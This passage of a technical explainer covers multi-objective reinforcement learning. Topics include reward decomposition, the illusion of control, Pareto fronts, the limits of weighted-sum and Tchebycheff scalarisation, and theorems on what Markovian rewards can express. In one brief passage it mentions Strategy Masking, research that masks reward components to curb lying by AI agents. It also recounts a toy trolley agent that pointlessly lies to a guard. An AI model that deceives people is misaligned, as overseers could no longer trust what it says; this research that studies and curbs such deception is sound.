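| A uniformly random policy | 0.86 | 1 | Leaves |
| The executed policy, once settled | 0.9 | 1 | Leaves |

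Random-policy values work here, but nobody intends to run a random policy. Laroche and colleagues point out that an agent using these values would avoid crossing a bridge, since a random walker would probably fall off.

### Testing the three options

Laroche and colleagues compared the options in Pac-Boy, a simplified maze game. The maze has 75 possible fruit positions, each with a 50% chance of holding a fruit at the start. Each fruit gives a reward of +1, and touching either of two randomly moving ghosts gives -10. Each possible fruit position had its own learner, which received only the agent's position and whether that fruit was still there.

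With γ = 0.9, the learners that evaluated their own best policies produced the predicted paralysis. Pac-Boy went to the centre of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close, and it scored barely better than a simple linear baseline. Learners that evaluated a random policy did better but rarely ate all the fruit. Learners that evaluated the arbiter's policy came close to the best possible play, even though the optimality proof didn't apply to them because they had a limited view of the state.

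Lowering γ to 0.4 also ended the paralysis, and play was again nearly optimal. But a reward ten steps away then counts for only about 0.0001 of its value, compared with 0.35 at γ = 0.9. When Laroche and colleagues added random noise to the rewards, the low-γ learners could no longer detect distant fruit. The learners that evaluated the arbiter's policy still beat them, even with 100 times as much noise variance.

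Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, found the same fault with ethical theories as the components. Their agent divides its credence between utilitarianism, which here counts the people harmed, and deontology, which penalises harm that the agent itself causes. A runaway trolley is heading for several people. The agent can stop it by pushing a large man onto the track, but a guard protects the man, so the agent must first lie to the guard. Lying and then not pushing is pointless under both theories, because the people still die and the agent has told a lie.

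An invented example shows why an agent might do it anyway. Suppose five people are on the track, so the utilitarian reward is −5 if they die and −1 if the man dies. The deontological reward is −0.5 for lying and −5 for pushing, and the two theories have equal weight.

- Once the agent has lied, pushing scores −1 − 5 = −6 and not pushing scores −5, so it doesn't push.
- At the first step, the utilitarian learner values lying at −1, because its own best next action is to push. The deontological learner values lying at −0.5, because its own best next action is not to push. The sum is −1.5, against −5 for doing nothing.

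So the agent lies, then doesn't push, and ends with −5.5, when doing nothing would have given −5. Each learner computes its values as if it will control the next action, which is known as the illusion of control.

In the experiment, Q-learning led to lying without pushing across many combinations of credences and numbers of people at risk. With a Sarsa-style update, this happened only rarely, near the boundaries between decisions, and Ecoffet and Lehman attribute those cases to unstable training. They made one training run per method and report the results as plots rather than rates, so the experiment shows that the fault occurs in trained networks but not how common it would be elsewhere.

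### Hybrid Reward Architecture

In *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) deliberately evaluated the wrong policy, despite the harm this can cause, because the resulting values are much easier to learn. The value of one pellet in a maze depends mainly on where the player is, whereas the value of the whole game depends on every pellet and ghost at once. They accepted a policy that might not be optimal because the agent could learn it.

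The first test used a 10 × 10 grid with five fruits placed among ten possible locations. One network predicted a separate value for each location, and an otherwise identical network learned only the total value in the standard way. The network with separate values clearly did better, and it did best when those values were for a random policy.

The main test was Ms. Pac-Man, then one of the hardest of the standard Atari games for learning agents. Every pellet, fruit and ghost had its own reward function. The system learned close to 1,800 small value functions, each covering about a thousand states, while the full game has around 10⁷⁷. The scores below are for games started from the usual position and from random points in a human player's games. A3C was a leading general-purpose algorithm at the time.

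| Player | Usual start | Random start |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid Reward Architecture | 25,304 | 23,770 |
| Human | 15,693 | 15,375 |
| Best earlier program | 6,673 | 2,251 |
| A3C with object positions as input | 2,423 | 589 |

These results are from 2017 and are weak evidence of what current agents can do. They also don't isolate the effect of decomposition, because van Seijen and colleagues gave their system object positions, a separate value function for each place on the map, a hand-set penalty for touching a ghost and special exploration bonuses. The A3C comparison rules out object positions alone as the explanation, since they barely helped that algorithm.

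With a plain sum, the score rose to about 10,000 points and then began to fall. As the system learned more about the ghosts, their negative values outweighed the values of the few pellets left near the end of a level, so Ms. Pac-Man kept away from the ghosts. The winning version instead rescaled the combined value of everything worth points to between 0 and 1 before adding the ghost values. Because the components were separate, the developers could see which part of the total caused the problem and change only that part.

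### Component values as a design tool

MacGlashan and colleagues' main purpose was this kind of diagnosis. Their agent learns a value for each component under the policy it is actually following, which avoids the illusion of control. The policy trains on the sum of these values.

Learning several predictions is harder than learning one. When MacGlashan and colleagues tested a straightforward version of their method on eight simulated control tasks, it did markedly worse than the ordinary algorithm, soft actor-critic. Two changes closed the gap. The first concerned the algorithm's two value networks, whose lower estimate it uses to guard against overestimates. Comparing the networks' totals worked better than taking the lower value for each component separately. The second was a training method that stops improvement in one component's prediction from making another's worse. With both changes,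 the decomposed agent slightly outperformed the ordinary one overall, although its results varied more.

A component's value doesn't show how much it affects behaviour. A reward of 100 that arrives whatever the agent does has a large value but no effect on any decision. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore introduced a measure called influence, which compares the direction training would push the agent's action with and without the component. If removing the component doesn't change that direction, its influence is zero.

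They used these tools to find faults in familiar tasks. In Lunar Lander, where the agent must set a spacecraft down gently, the predicted reward for landing stayed flat after touchdown instead of rising as the reward approached. The simulator gives this reward many steps after touchdown, and the agent's inputs don't change in the meantime. Adding an input for the time since the craft stopped moving improved the prediction. The predicted value of the crash penalty was sometimes positive, which is impossible for a penalty, so they constrained its sign. This made the predictions easier to interpret but didn't improve the landings.

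A third example comes from a two-legged robot on an obstacle course. Early in training, the penalty for falling had far more influence than the reward for moving forward, and the agent tended to stand still. MacGlashan and colleagues started the penalty's weight at 0.01 and raised it gradually to 1. Over ten trials, these agents made significantly more early progress than agents trained with a constant weight. Someone who had only the total reward would have seen a low score and had to guess the cause.

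MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that re-weighting has an important limit, because component values describe only the policy the agent has learned. In the two-exit example, an agent that exits left has component values (1, 0). If the second component's weight rises to 3, we can correctly calculate that this policy is still worth 1. But a retrained agent would exit right and get 3, which the old policy's values from the starting state don't show. Q-values for other first actions give a partial answer, since they cover a single departure from the policy but not a wholly new policy.

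More recently, *Strategy Masking* (2025) used decomposition to control behaviour as well as diagnose it. The method keeps separate reward dimensions for particular characteristics of actions, so that a designer can alter or mask one, and the paper applies it to lying by AI agents. Masking a component after training would have the same limit. If the remaining values come from a policy that followed the full sum, they don't show what the best policy without that component would achieve.

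### Do component values help people understand an agent?

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested this with 124 people who had no training in AI. They watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four targets at each of 14 decision points. The agent predicted six kinds of reward separately, such as damage to enemy forts and damage to friendly ones. One group saw these predictions as bars for each possible action, a second saw maps of which parts of the screen most affected the predictions, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. At the end, all the participants described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

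People who saw the reward bars, with or without the maps, scored significantly higher than those who didn't (p = 0.012). But only the group that saw both did significantly better than the group that saw neither. The study found no evidence that any group got better at predicting the agent's next move as the session went on. The bars seem to have helped people describe the agent, but not necessarily predict what it would do.

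The agent often predicted heavy penalties for damaging friendly units even when it was considering an attack on an enemy, although it never seemed to attack a friendly unit unless it had no other option. Eight participants noticed this fault, all of whom had seen the reward bars. Anderson and colleagues traced it to the Sarsa update. The agent took some random actions during training, and its values included the damage those actions might do. Evaluating the executed policy avoids the illusion of control, but if that policy includes random exploration, the values will include the resulting mistakes.

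### When the components' averages are not enough

The values so far have all been averages. Unlike the average, the spread of the total depends on whether the components tend to be high on the same runs.

Suppose the robot's returns for deliveries and for care are each either 0 or 10, with equal probability. In one building, a crowded day lowers both returns, so the total is either 0 or 20. In another, crowds bring more parcels and more collisions, so whenever one return is 10 the other is 0, and the total is always 10. The average total is 10 in both buildings, but the chance of a total below 5 is one half in the first and zero in the second.

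Two separate learners can't tell these buildings apart, even if each learns the full probability distribution of its own return. The variance of the total is

Var(G1 + G2) = Var(G1) + Var(G2) + 2·Cov(G1, G2)

where G1 and G2 are the component returns and Cov is their covariance, which measures how they vary together. Each variance is 25 here. The covariance is 25 in the first building and −25 in the second, so the total's variance is 100 or 0. Neither learner has any information about the covariance.

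A learner that receives only the summed reward avoids this difficulty because it can learn the distribution of the total directly. Here, the sum keeps information that separate learning loses. But knowing the distribution of the total doesn't help with other ways of combining the returns. If the designer cares about the lower of the two returns on each run, the average score is 5 in the first building and 0 in the second. Calculating these averages requires the joint distribution, meaning the probability of each pair of returns.

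An agent that learned the joint distribution could answer all of these questions for its current policy, but the size of that distribution grows quickly with the number of components. If each return is sorted into ten bins, two separate distributions need 20 numbers and the joint distribution needs 100. For six components, as in the strategy game, they need 60 and one million.

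## Which trade-offs can a weighted sum not select?

A designer can get the robot to learn different trade-offs between deliveries and care by changing their weights. But some reasonable trade-offs aren't the best choice under any weights, so the robot won't learn them.

### The Pareto front

One policy dominates another if its value is at least as high in every component and higher in at least one. For example, policy B, with values (7, 8), dominates a policy with values (7, 5), but not policy A, with values (10, 4). A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy dominates it. The value vectors of all Pareto optimal policies form the Pareto front.

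If all the weights are positive, any policy with the highest weighted sum is Pareto optimal. A policy that dominated it would have at least as much of every component and more of at least one, so its weighted sum would be higher, which is a contradiction.

The proof fails if a weight is zero. If care has zero weight, policy A ties with a policy worth (10, 0), and the agent may learn either. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) shows that when some weights are zero, the chosen policy is guaranteed to be only weakly Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy is better in every component.

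### A balanced policy that no weights select

Is every Pareto-optimal policy the best one for some weights? Suppose the robot has only three deterministic policies for getting down a busy corridor. It can rush, which is worth (10, 0), wait for the corridor to empty, which is worth (0, 10), or drive at a moderate speed, which is worth (4, 4). None of these dominates another, so all three are Pareto optimal.

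With non-negative weights w1 and w2 that are not both zero, rushing scores 10·w1, waiting scores 10·w2 and moderate driving scores 4·(w1 + w2). The larger of 10·w1 and 10·w2 is at least their average, 5·(w1 + w2), which is more than 4·(w1 + w2). So either rushing or waiting beats moderate driving, whatever the weights.

The outcome depends on whether moderate driving lies above or below the straight line between the other two policies, which passes through (5, 5). If moderate driving were worth (6, 6), it would win whenever w1 was between 0.4 and 0.6, with the weights adding up to 1.

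In geometry, the convex hull of a set of points is the region inside a rubber band stretched around them. A weighted sum always reaches its maximum on the part of the band that faces up and to the right. The point (4, 4) is on the opposite side of the triangle, below the edge that joins (10, 0) and (0, 10). Roijers and colleagues point out that the multi-objective literature uses "convex hull" more narrowly, for the set of policies optimal under at least one choice of weights. Here that set contains rushing and waiting but not moderate driving.

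*An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2025) credits a 2008 paper by Vamplew and others with showing that, in reinforcement learning, linear scalarisation cannot find deterministic policies whose values lie in concave regions of the front, where the front bends inwards.

People may well want a policy in such a region. Roijers and colleagues imagine a mining company that can send equipment to a site with one mineral, a second site with another, or a third with smaller amounts of both. The owner might prefer the mixed site because it partly satisfies clients with different interests. If the mixed site's yields are low enough, no pair of mineral prices makes it the most profitable choice, so no weighted sum of the two yields can represent the owner's preference.

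### What a coin flip changes

The robot could also toss a coin at the start of each run, then rush on heads and wait on tails. Its expected returns would be

½·(10, 0) + ½·(0, 10) = (5, 5)

This dominates (4, 4), so moderate driving is no longer Pareto optimal once the robot may randomise.

More generally, the achievable value vectors of stochastic policies form a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides, finitely many corners and no dents. Grand-Clément's proof uses the discounted frequency with which a policy visits each state and takes each action there. Each component's value is the sum of these frequencies weighted by that component's rewards, so it is linear in the frequencies. The possible frequencies form a polytope whose corners come from deterministic policies that depend only on the current state. A linear function maps a polytope to another polytope, so every achievable value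 vector is a weighted average of the value vectors of those deterministic policies.

Every Pareto-optimal stochastic policy therefore has the highest weighted sum for some positive weights. With two components, the front is either a single point or a series of straight edges that slope downwards. For each edge, we can choose weights that give all its points the same score, and no achievable point scores higher. In the corridor, those weights are equal.

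Randomising between the deterministic policies that are best for the various weights is therefore enough to reach any point on the front. Roijers and colleagues add that the mixture should use neighbouring policies on the front, because mixing two distant ones can produce a value below the front.

Randomising isn't always acceptable. Roijers and colleagues note that it may be inappropriate to decide a patient's treatment by flipping a coin. Grand-Clément objects on practical grounds that a randomised policy is hard to justify to the people who have to use it, because it leaves part of the decision to a random number generator.

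### Balanced on average, or on every run?

Another drawback of the coin flip is that no single run is balanced. Half the runs end with (10, 0) and half with (0, 10). This matters if the designer cares about the outcome of each run (ESR), but not if they care only about the expected returns (SER).

The minimum of the two returns makes the difference visible. Suppose each of the three deterministic policies gives the same returns on every run.

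| Policy | Expected returns | Minimum of the expected returns (SER) | Expected minimum per run (ESR) | Sum, under SER or ESR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rush | (10, 0) | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Wait | (0, 10) | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Drive moderately | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Toss a coin between rushing and waiting | (5, 5) | 5 | 0 | 10 |

The coin flip scores 5 under SER but 0 under ESR, while moderate driving scores 4 under both. The polytope result concerns expected returns, so it is not a reason to reject moderate driving if each run has to be acceptable.

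For a weighted sum, the two criteria always give the same result, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. A weighted sum therefore can't be used to favor balanced runs under either criterion. Even a policy that gave (5, 5) on every run would only tie with the coin flip, rushing and waiting.

If the same choice comes up repeatedly within a run, the robot can also balance the reward components by alternating between actions. Roijers and colleagues adapt an example from a 1982 paper by White, with one state and three actions whose rewards are (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). With γ = 0.9, always taking the third action gives a discounted return of (10, 10). Alternating between the other two gives about (15.8, 14.2), and every run has this return because there is no randomness. Alternating dominates always taking the third action whenever γ is above 0.5.

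The timing of a coin toss also matters. A single toss at the start gives either (30, 0) or (0, 30). A new toss at every step has the same expected value, (15, 15), but the standard deviation of each return is about 3.4 instead of 15. The equally weighted sum is 20 for the constant (1, 1) policy and 30 for all the other policies here. Training on the sum would therefore steer the agent away from (1, 1), but would not favour alternation over taking the first action forever.

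### Why trying many weights can miss solutions

Designers who don't know the right weights often train an agent for each of many weight settings and choose among the results. *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) describes sweeping the weights in this way as an already standard technique in engineering. A sweep can't find a point in a dent in the front, and it can also do badly on a front without dents.

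A weighted sum cannot single out a trade-off inside a flat stretch of the front. If the robot in the corridor may randomise, the front is the straight line from (10, 0) to (0, 10). Rushing is best when w1 is above 0.5, waiting is best when it is below 0.5, and every point on the line ties when it is exactly 0.5. A sweep over eleven evenly spaced weights from 0 to 1 would therefore produce rushing five times, waiting five times and one arbitrary policy from the line. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point with two actions worth (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). All the points between them correspond to the same weights, so finding them would require all the solutions to one optimisation problem, and a learning algorithm normally returns only one.

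A sweep can also miss a policy at a corner of the front. Suppose we add a policy C, with (8.6, 6), to A, with (10, 4), and B, with (7, 8). C has the highest weighted sum of the three only when w1 is between about 0.556 and 0.588. A sweep in steps of 0.1 selects B at 0.5 and A at 0.6, so it misses C.

Even on a smoothly curved front, evenly spaced weights don't give evenly spaced solutions. Suppose the robot can choose any speed, and a delivery value of x (between 0 and 10) allows a care value of 10 − x²/10. With weights w1 on delivery and w2 on care, the best x is 5·w1/w2, up to the limit of 10.

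| Weight on deliveries | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery value | 0 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 3.3 | 5 | 7.5 | 10 |
| Care value | 10 | 10.0 | 9.8 | 9.5 | 8.9 | 7.5 | 4.4 | 0 |

Five of the eleven settings fall in the first third of the delivery range, and four others give the same extreme policy. None of the eleven gives a care value between 4.4 and 0. In a separate paper, Das and Dennis propose a method that turns evenly spaced parameters into evenly spaced points on the front, and note that weighted sums lack this property.

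### Tchebycheff scalarisation

Qiu and colleagues recommend a different scalarisation function, named after the mathematician Pafnuty Chebyshev (the spelling varies). It measures how far a policy falls short of the best achievable value in each component, weights these shortfalls and takes the largest:

max over i of λi·(Vi* + ι − Vi)

Here Vi is the policy's value in component i, Vi* is the highest value any policy achieves in that component, λi is the component's weight and ι is a small positive constant. The agent tries to minimize this number.

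In the corridor, the best achievable value is 10 for each component. If we ignore ι and set both weights to 0.5, rushing has shortfalls of 0 and 10 and scores 5, as does waiting. Moderate driving has a shortfall of 6 on each component and scores 3, the lowest of the three, so it is the best deterministic policy. It remains the best for any λ1 between 0.375 and 0.625.

Tchebycheff scalarisation also works on the flat front that appears when the robot can randomise. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 select (5, 5), and weights of 0.7 and 0.3 select (7, 3). Each point on the line has its own weights, so sweeping the weights can find points all along it. But the function is applied to expected returns, so it still ranks the coin flip above moderate driving, with scores of 2.5 and 3 (lower is better).

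Qiu and colleagues prove that, with positive weights, the solutions cover every weakly Pareto-optimal policy, whether or not the agent may randomise. This includes every Pareto-optimal policy, but some solutions may be only weakly Pareto optimal. For example, policies worth (4, 4) and (4, 6) both have a largest shortfall of 6, so they tie under equal weights, although (4, 6) is better. If only one value vector achieves the best score, it is Pareto optimal. Qiu and colleagues also analyse a smoothed version of the function, in which the choice of weights can separate Pareto-optimal policies from those that are only weakly Pareto optimal.

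The plain minimum can also produce ties of this kind. Grand-Clément shows that if the set of achievable values is closed and bounded, at least one policy with the highest minimum is Pareto optimal, but others with the same minimum may be dominated.

Tchebycheff scalarisation makes learning harder, because the largest shortfall isn't a sum of per-step rewards. Qiu and colleagues rewrite the problem so that an algorithm can alternate between updating the policy and updating the weights on the shortfalls. In their analysis, the amount of experience needed grows roughly with 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error, so cutting the error to a tenth takes about a hundred times as much data. In another version of the algorithm, the agent explores once and can then compute a policy for any weights without exploring again.

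These algorithms work only for stochastic policies. A weighted sum leaves gaps in the Pareto front only when policies must be deterministic, and Qiu and colleagues leave efficient learning of deterministic policies as an open question.

### Measuring how much of the front agents find

Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, tested how much of the Pareto front different algorithms find in practice. MO Q-learning keeps a separate Q-value for each component and chooses actions with a scalarisation function, either a weighted sum or the Chebyshev function. It learns one policy at a time, so Shah and Jeewa trained a separate agent for each set of weights. Pareto Q-learning instead uses dominance between value vectors to learn many policies in one run.

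Their first environment was a version of Deep Sea Treasure, a standard test in which a submarine looks for treasure on a grid. The reward components are the value of the treasure, which is higher for more distant treasures, and a penalty of −1 for each step. The front has ten points and is concave, so in theory a weighted sum should find only its two ends. They tested eleven weight settings with γ = 0.9 and averaged the results over ten trials.

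| Measure | Weighted sum | Chebyshev | Pareto Q-learning | True front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions found | 2 | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| Hypervolume (higher is better) | 777.66 | 779.28 | 801.82 | 801.84 |
| Sparsity (lower means smaller gaps) | 343.79 | 259.81 | 10.02 | 8.76 |
| Distance from the true front (lower is better) | 4.12 | 3.61 | 0.14 | 0 |

The weighted sum found only the nearest treasure, with discounted returns of (1, −1), and the farthest, with (18.61, −8.64). The theorem predicts this, so more training wouldn't have helped.

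Hypervolume is the area that the solutions dominate, measured from a fixed reference point. The weighted sum reached 97% of the maximum hypervolume with only two of the ten solutions because the reference point, (0, −50), was far below the front. The farthest treasure alone covers about 770. A designer who looked only at hypervolume could easily overlook the missing solutions.

The Chebyshev result is more surprising because, in theory, that function can reach every point. Shah and Jeewa suggest that the scalarisation functions favour certain regions of the front. Another likely reason is that MO Q-learning applies the function to the Q-values at each state without keeping a record of past rewards. Ding and colleagues note that a non-linear function requires this record. The experiment is therefore evidence only against this way of using the Chebyshev function.

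How much the missing solutions matter again depends on whether randomising is allowed. Even Pareto Q-learning missed one point on the front, (6.78, −7.46). A submarine that tossed a coin to choose between the nearest and farthest treasures would average about (9.8, −4.8), which is better in both components. The treasures in between are useful mainly to someone who cares about the result of a single trip rather than the average over many.

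The second environment, Four-Room, has three components, one for each kind of object the agent can collect. Its true front is unknown, and it has too many states for Pareto Q-learning, which stores its values in a table. The weighted sum did better here, with a hypervolume of 71.38 compared with 49 for Chebyshev. It also found more solutions, though Shah and Jeewa give the counts as 12 and 9 in their results table and as 14 and 11 in the text. Either way, most of the 64 weight settings produced a duplicate solution or no useful one.

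In both environments, the scalarised agents sometimes found a solution during training and later lost it. Saving copies of the policies during training would presumably prevent this, so it is a less fundamental problem than the concave region of the front. The study covers only two small environments, one chosen for its concave front, and compares Pareto Q-learning with the other methods in only one of the two. It shows that gaps in coverage can be large, but not how common they are in realistic tasks.

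### Which policies are enough?

When both rewards come from the same environment, policies that depend only on the current state can reach the whole front of expected returns, as long as they may randomise. Grand-Clément proves this and shows that it can fail when each component has its own transition probabilities. Components have different transition probabilities when, for example, a designer doesn't know which of two environments the agent will face and treats its performance in each as a component.

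Suppose in environment 1, action a gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, while action b does nothing. In environment 2, b gives a reward of 4 and ends the run, while a does nothing. The agent can't observe which environment it is in, and γ = 0.5. These numbers give the same values as one of Grand-Clément's examples.

- An agent without memory that tosses a fair coin at every step gets (0.67, 2.67).
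- An agent that tries a and then b gets (1, 2), because in environment 2 it wastes one step.
- An agent that tries b and then a gets (0.5, 4).
- Tossing a coin once to choose between these two orders gives (0.75, 3), which dominates the result without memory.

Memory helps because the agent knows what it has already tried. With memory and randomisation, the achievable values again form a convex set, so every Pareto-optimal policy still maximises some weighted sum. But adding the rewards no longer gives an ordinary decision process, because no single set of transition probabilities goes with the summed reward. Even with two environments and equal weights, finding the best policy is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

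## Which goals can a summed reward express?

A weighted sum of deliveries and care can't select moderate driving in the corridor. Another reward that still gives the agent one number per step might, depending on what it means for a reward to express a goal.

### Two standards for expressing a goal

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) distinguishes two standards for a reward. It might only have to make the right policy optimal, or it might have to rank all policies correctly.

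If a policy chooses a definite action in each state, it is easy to design a reward that makes it the only optimal policy. The agent gets 0 when it takes the policy's action and −1 when it takes any other. A reward of this kind can teach the robot to drive moderately. But the designer has to know the right policy beforehand, and the reward treats all departures from it alike, so rushing and waiting both score −1 even if the designer considers one worse than the other.

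Some goals fail even this standard. Suppose the robot works alternately in two rooms and can unload with either arm. The designer wants it to use a different arm in each room so that the arms wear evenly, but doesn't mind which arm it uses in which room. With a single Markovian reward, the best actions in one room don't depend on what the robot does in the other. If left-right and right-left are both optimal, then left-left and right-right must be optimal too. Skalse and Abate give the similar example of an agent that should always go in the same direction. They also point out that no such reward makes it uniquely optimal to play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability.

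Skalse and Abate mainly use the stricter standard because training in a complex environment rarely finds the optimal policy, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly.

### If any single reward works, a weighted sum works

Suppose a goal ranks policies using only their values under each component reward. Skalse and Abate prove that if a single Markovian reward produces the same ranking, then so does some weighted sum of the component rewards.

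The single-reward problem must have the same states, actions, transition probabilities, starting distribution and discount factor as the original. The weights can be any real numbers, including zero and negative ones. A weighted sum is itself a Markovian reward, so weighted sums can express exactly as many of these goals as single rewards can.

This proof, like Grand-Clément's proof about the Pareto front, uses the discounted frequency with which a policy takes each action in each state, because the policy's value under any reward is linear in these frequencies.

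1. Suppose a reward R reproduces the goal's order. If two policies have the same value in every component, the goal ranks them equally, so R must give them the same value.
2. Take a policy that gives every action some probability. We can shift its frequencies slightly in any direction that the environment permits, and the result still belongs to some policy. If a shift leaves every component value unchanged, then by step 1 it also leaves the value under R unchanged.
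3. By linear algebra, the value under R must then be a weighted sum of the component values, plus a constant. The constant doesn't affect the order.

### Four goals that no single reward can rank

Skalse and Abate apply the theorem to four common kinds of goal. The table describes each for two components and lists the special cases in which a single reward is enough.

| Goal | How it ranks policies | When a single reward is enough |
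|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic | By care, and by deliveries only if care is equal | Deliveries never vary, or always rank policies in the same or the opposite order to care |
| Max-min | By the lower of the two values | The same component is the lower one under every policy |
| Threshold-counting | By how many components reach their thresholds | All policies reach the same thresholds |
| Constrained | By care below a threshold, and by deliveries once care has reached it | No policy reaches the threshold, every policy does, or both components rank policies identically |

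The list for max-min is slightly incomplete. If r2 is always twice r1, and values can be positive or negative, neither component is always the lower one. But the minimum still rises whenever r1's value does, so r1 alone gives the right order.

The corridor example shows why a summed reward can't express three of these goals. Rushing is worth (10, 0), waiting is worth (0, 10), and a coin toss between them is worth (5, 5). Any single reward gives the coin toss the average of the other two values, so the toss can't score higher than both. But under the max-min goal it does, because it scores 5 and the other two score 0. If both thresholds are 5, the toss meets both, while rushing and waiting meet one each. If the goal is to maximise deliveries with care of at least 5, the toss is again best, because rushing isn't careful enough and waiting delivers nothing.

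Skalse and Abate suggest a different intuition, that the best action may depend on how much of each reward the agent has already received. This is true if the minimum is taken over the returns within each run. If it is taken over expected returns, memoryless policies can reach the whole Pareto front as long as they may randomise, so a need for memory isn't the obstacle.

A summed reward cannot express lexicographic goals, for another reason. Suppose care has absolute priority over deliveries, and that waiting is worth (0, 10) in deliveries and care, walking pace (2, 10) and rushing (10, 0). If deliveries have zero weight, waiting and walking pace tie, although walking pace should win. If deliveries have a weight of 0.01 and care has a weight of 1, the three policies score 10, 10.02 and 0.1, which ranks them correctly. But a robot that rushes once in a thousand trips and otherwise goes at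 walking pace is worth (2.008, 9.99), which scores 10.01. It beats waiting, even though it is less careful. With any smaller positive weight on deliveries, the same error occurs if the robot rushes rarely enough.

This failure depends on ranking randomised policies. A finite environment has finitely many deterministic policies without memory, so there is a smallest nonzero difference in care between them. A large enough weight on care therefore ranks them all lexicographically. To choose that weight, the designer would need to know the smallest difference, which changes from one environment to another.

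Skalse and Abate describe another kind of goal that depends on the environment in this way. For example, a robot might be required to always be able to return to its starting point, even if it never does. In a known building, a designer can list the places with no way back and penalize the robot for entering them, but that list would be wrong in another building. They show that a goal of this kind always has an equivalent reward in any one environment, but that no single reward works in all environments, except in trivial cases.

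### Harsanyi's theorem

Economists have a similar result about groups of people. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, considered how a group should rank lotteries, meaning options with uncertain outcomes, when its members disagree. The theorem has three premises:

- Each member ranks lotteries by their expected utility.
- The group also ranks lotteries by expected utility, with a utility function of its own.
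- If every member is indifferent between two lotteries, the group is too. This is called Pareto indifference.

It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant. By Pareto indifference, the group's valuation of a lottery depends only on the members' expected utilities. A fair coin toss between two lotteries gives each member the average of their two utilities, and it gives the group the average of its two valuations. The rule that maps the members' utilities to the group's valuation must therefore map averages to averages. As with Cauchy's equation earlier, a well-behaved rule with this property is a weighted sum plus a constant.

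When this is applied to rewards, each component is a member of the group, each run is an outcome, and the component's return is its utility. But Harsanyi's theorem assumes finitely many outcomes and considers every lottery over them. An agent may have infinitely many possible runs, and its policies can produce only some of the lotteries over those runs. Skalse and Abate point out that the theorem doesn't hold in general under these conditions, so their own theorem needed a separate proof.

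Pareto indifference allows negative weights. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) gives the example of a choice that matters only to a sociopath, where the group may prefer the opposite of what the sociopath wants. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) instead assumes strong Pareto, which implies Pareto indifference and also requires the group to prefer an option if some members prefer it and none object. This rules out negative weights on anything a member could want without opposition.

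*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that small violations of the Pareto premise still lead to a nearly linear rule. Disagreement about probabilities is more serious. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives* states that Harsanyi's theorem fails if members use their own subjective probabilities instead of shared ones. A robot might have this problem if its delivery and care predictions came from different models of the building.

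### The reward hypothesis and its axioms

Harsanyi assumed that the group has a utility function. Richard Sutton went further in his reward hypothesis and proposed that any goal can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single reward received over time.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) identifies the conditions a goal must meet for a summed reward to express it. The paper represents a goal as a preference between lotteries over histories, where a history is a finite sequence of observations and actions. A Markovian reward can represent the goal if and only if the preference satisfies five axioms.

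| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two lotteries, one is better or they are equally good |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C |
| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better |
| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B |
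| Temporal γ-indifference | Adding the same step before A and B multiplies the difference between them by a number from 0 to 1 that depends only on that step |

The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms (completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity) guarantee a utility function over histories whose expected value ranks the lotteries. If temporal γ-indifference also holds, the utility of a step followed by a history is the reward for the step plus γ times the utility of the history. Here γ may vary from step to step, whereas Skalse and Abate keep it fixed.

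The two-armed robot's goal violates temporal γ-indifference. Using the right arm in the next room is better than using the left if the robot has just used its left arm, but worse if it has just used its right. The axiom allows an earlier step to shrink the difference between two futures, but not to reverse it.

Bowling and colleagues also assume that two policies are equally good if they produce the same histories. This assumption fails for a designer who cares what the robot would do in a room it never enters.

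### What a richer state can restore

A goal that satisfies every axiom except temporal γ-indifference can still be expressed as a single reward. Bowling and colleagues define the reward for a step as the utility of the history after the step minus the utility of the history before it. When these rewards are added, the intermediate utilities cancel, as in potential-based shaping, and the sum is the utility of the whole history. The reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, but it is Markovian if the state records the relevant history.

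For the two-armed robot, the state only has to include the last arm used, and the reward can be 1 for switching arms. If the designer cares about the minimum of the two returns on each run, the state has to include both running totals, and the reward is the change in their minimum. Without discounting, a run with component rewards (4, 0) and then (0, 4) gets a single reward of 0 and then 4, while a run with (4, 0) twice gets 0 both times. This doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate's theorem, which applies only when the states are fixed and the goal depends on expected returns.

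The same repair helps with some forms of risk aversion. A designer may prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or 0, even though the gamble averages 5.5. Economists often model this by applying a concave function, such as the logarithm, to the total. Skalse and Abate prove that if γ is at least 0.5 and two Markovian rewards rank all conceivable runs in the same order, their returns differ only by a positive scale factor and a constant. So no Markovian reward on the original states has a return equal to the logarithm of the original return. They note that the result can fail when we consider only the runs possible in a particular environment, such as a tree, where only one path leads to each state and the state therefore already records the history.

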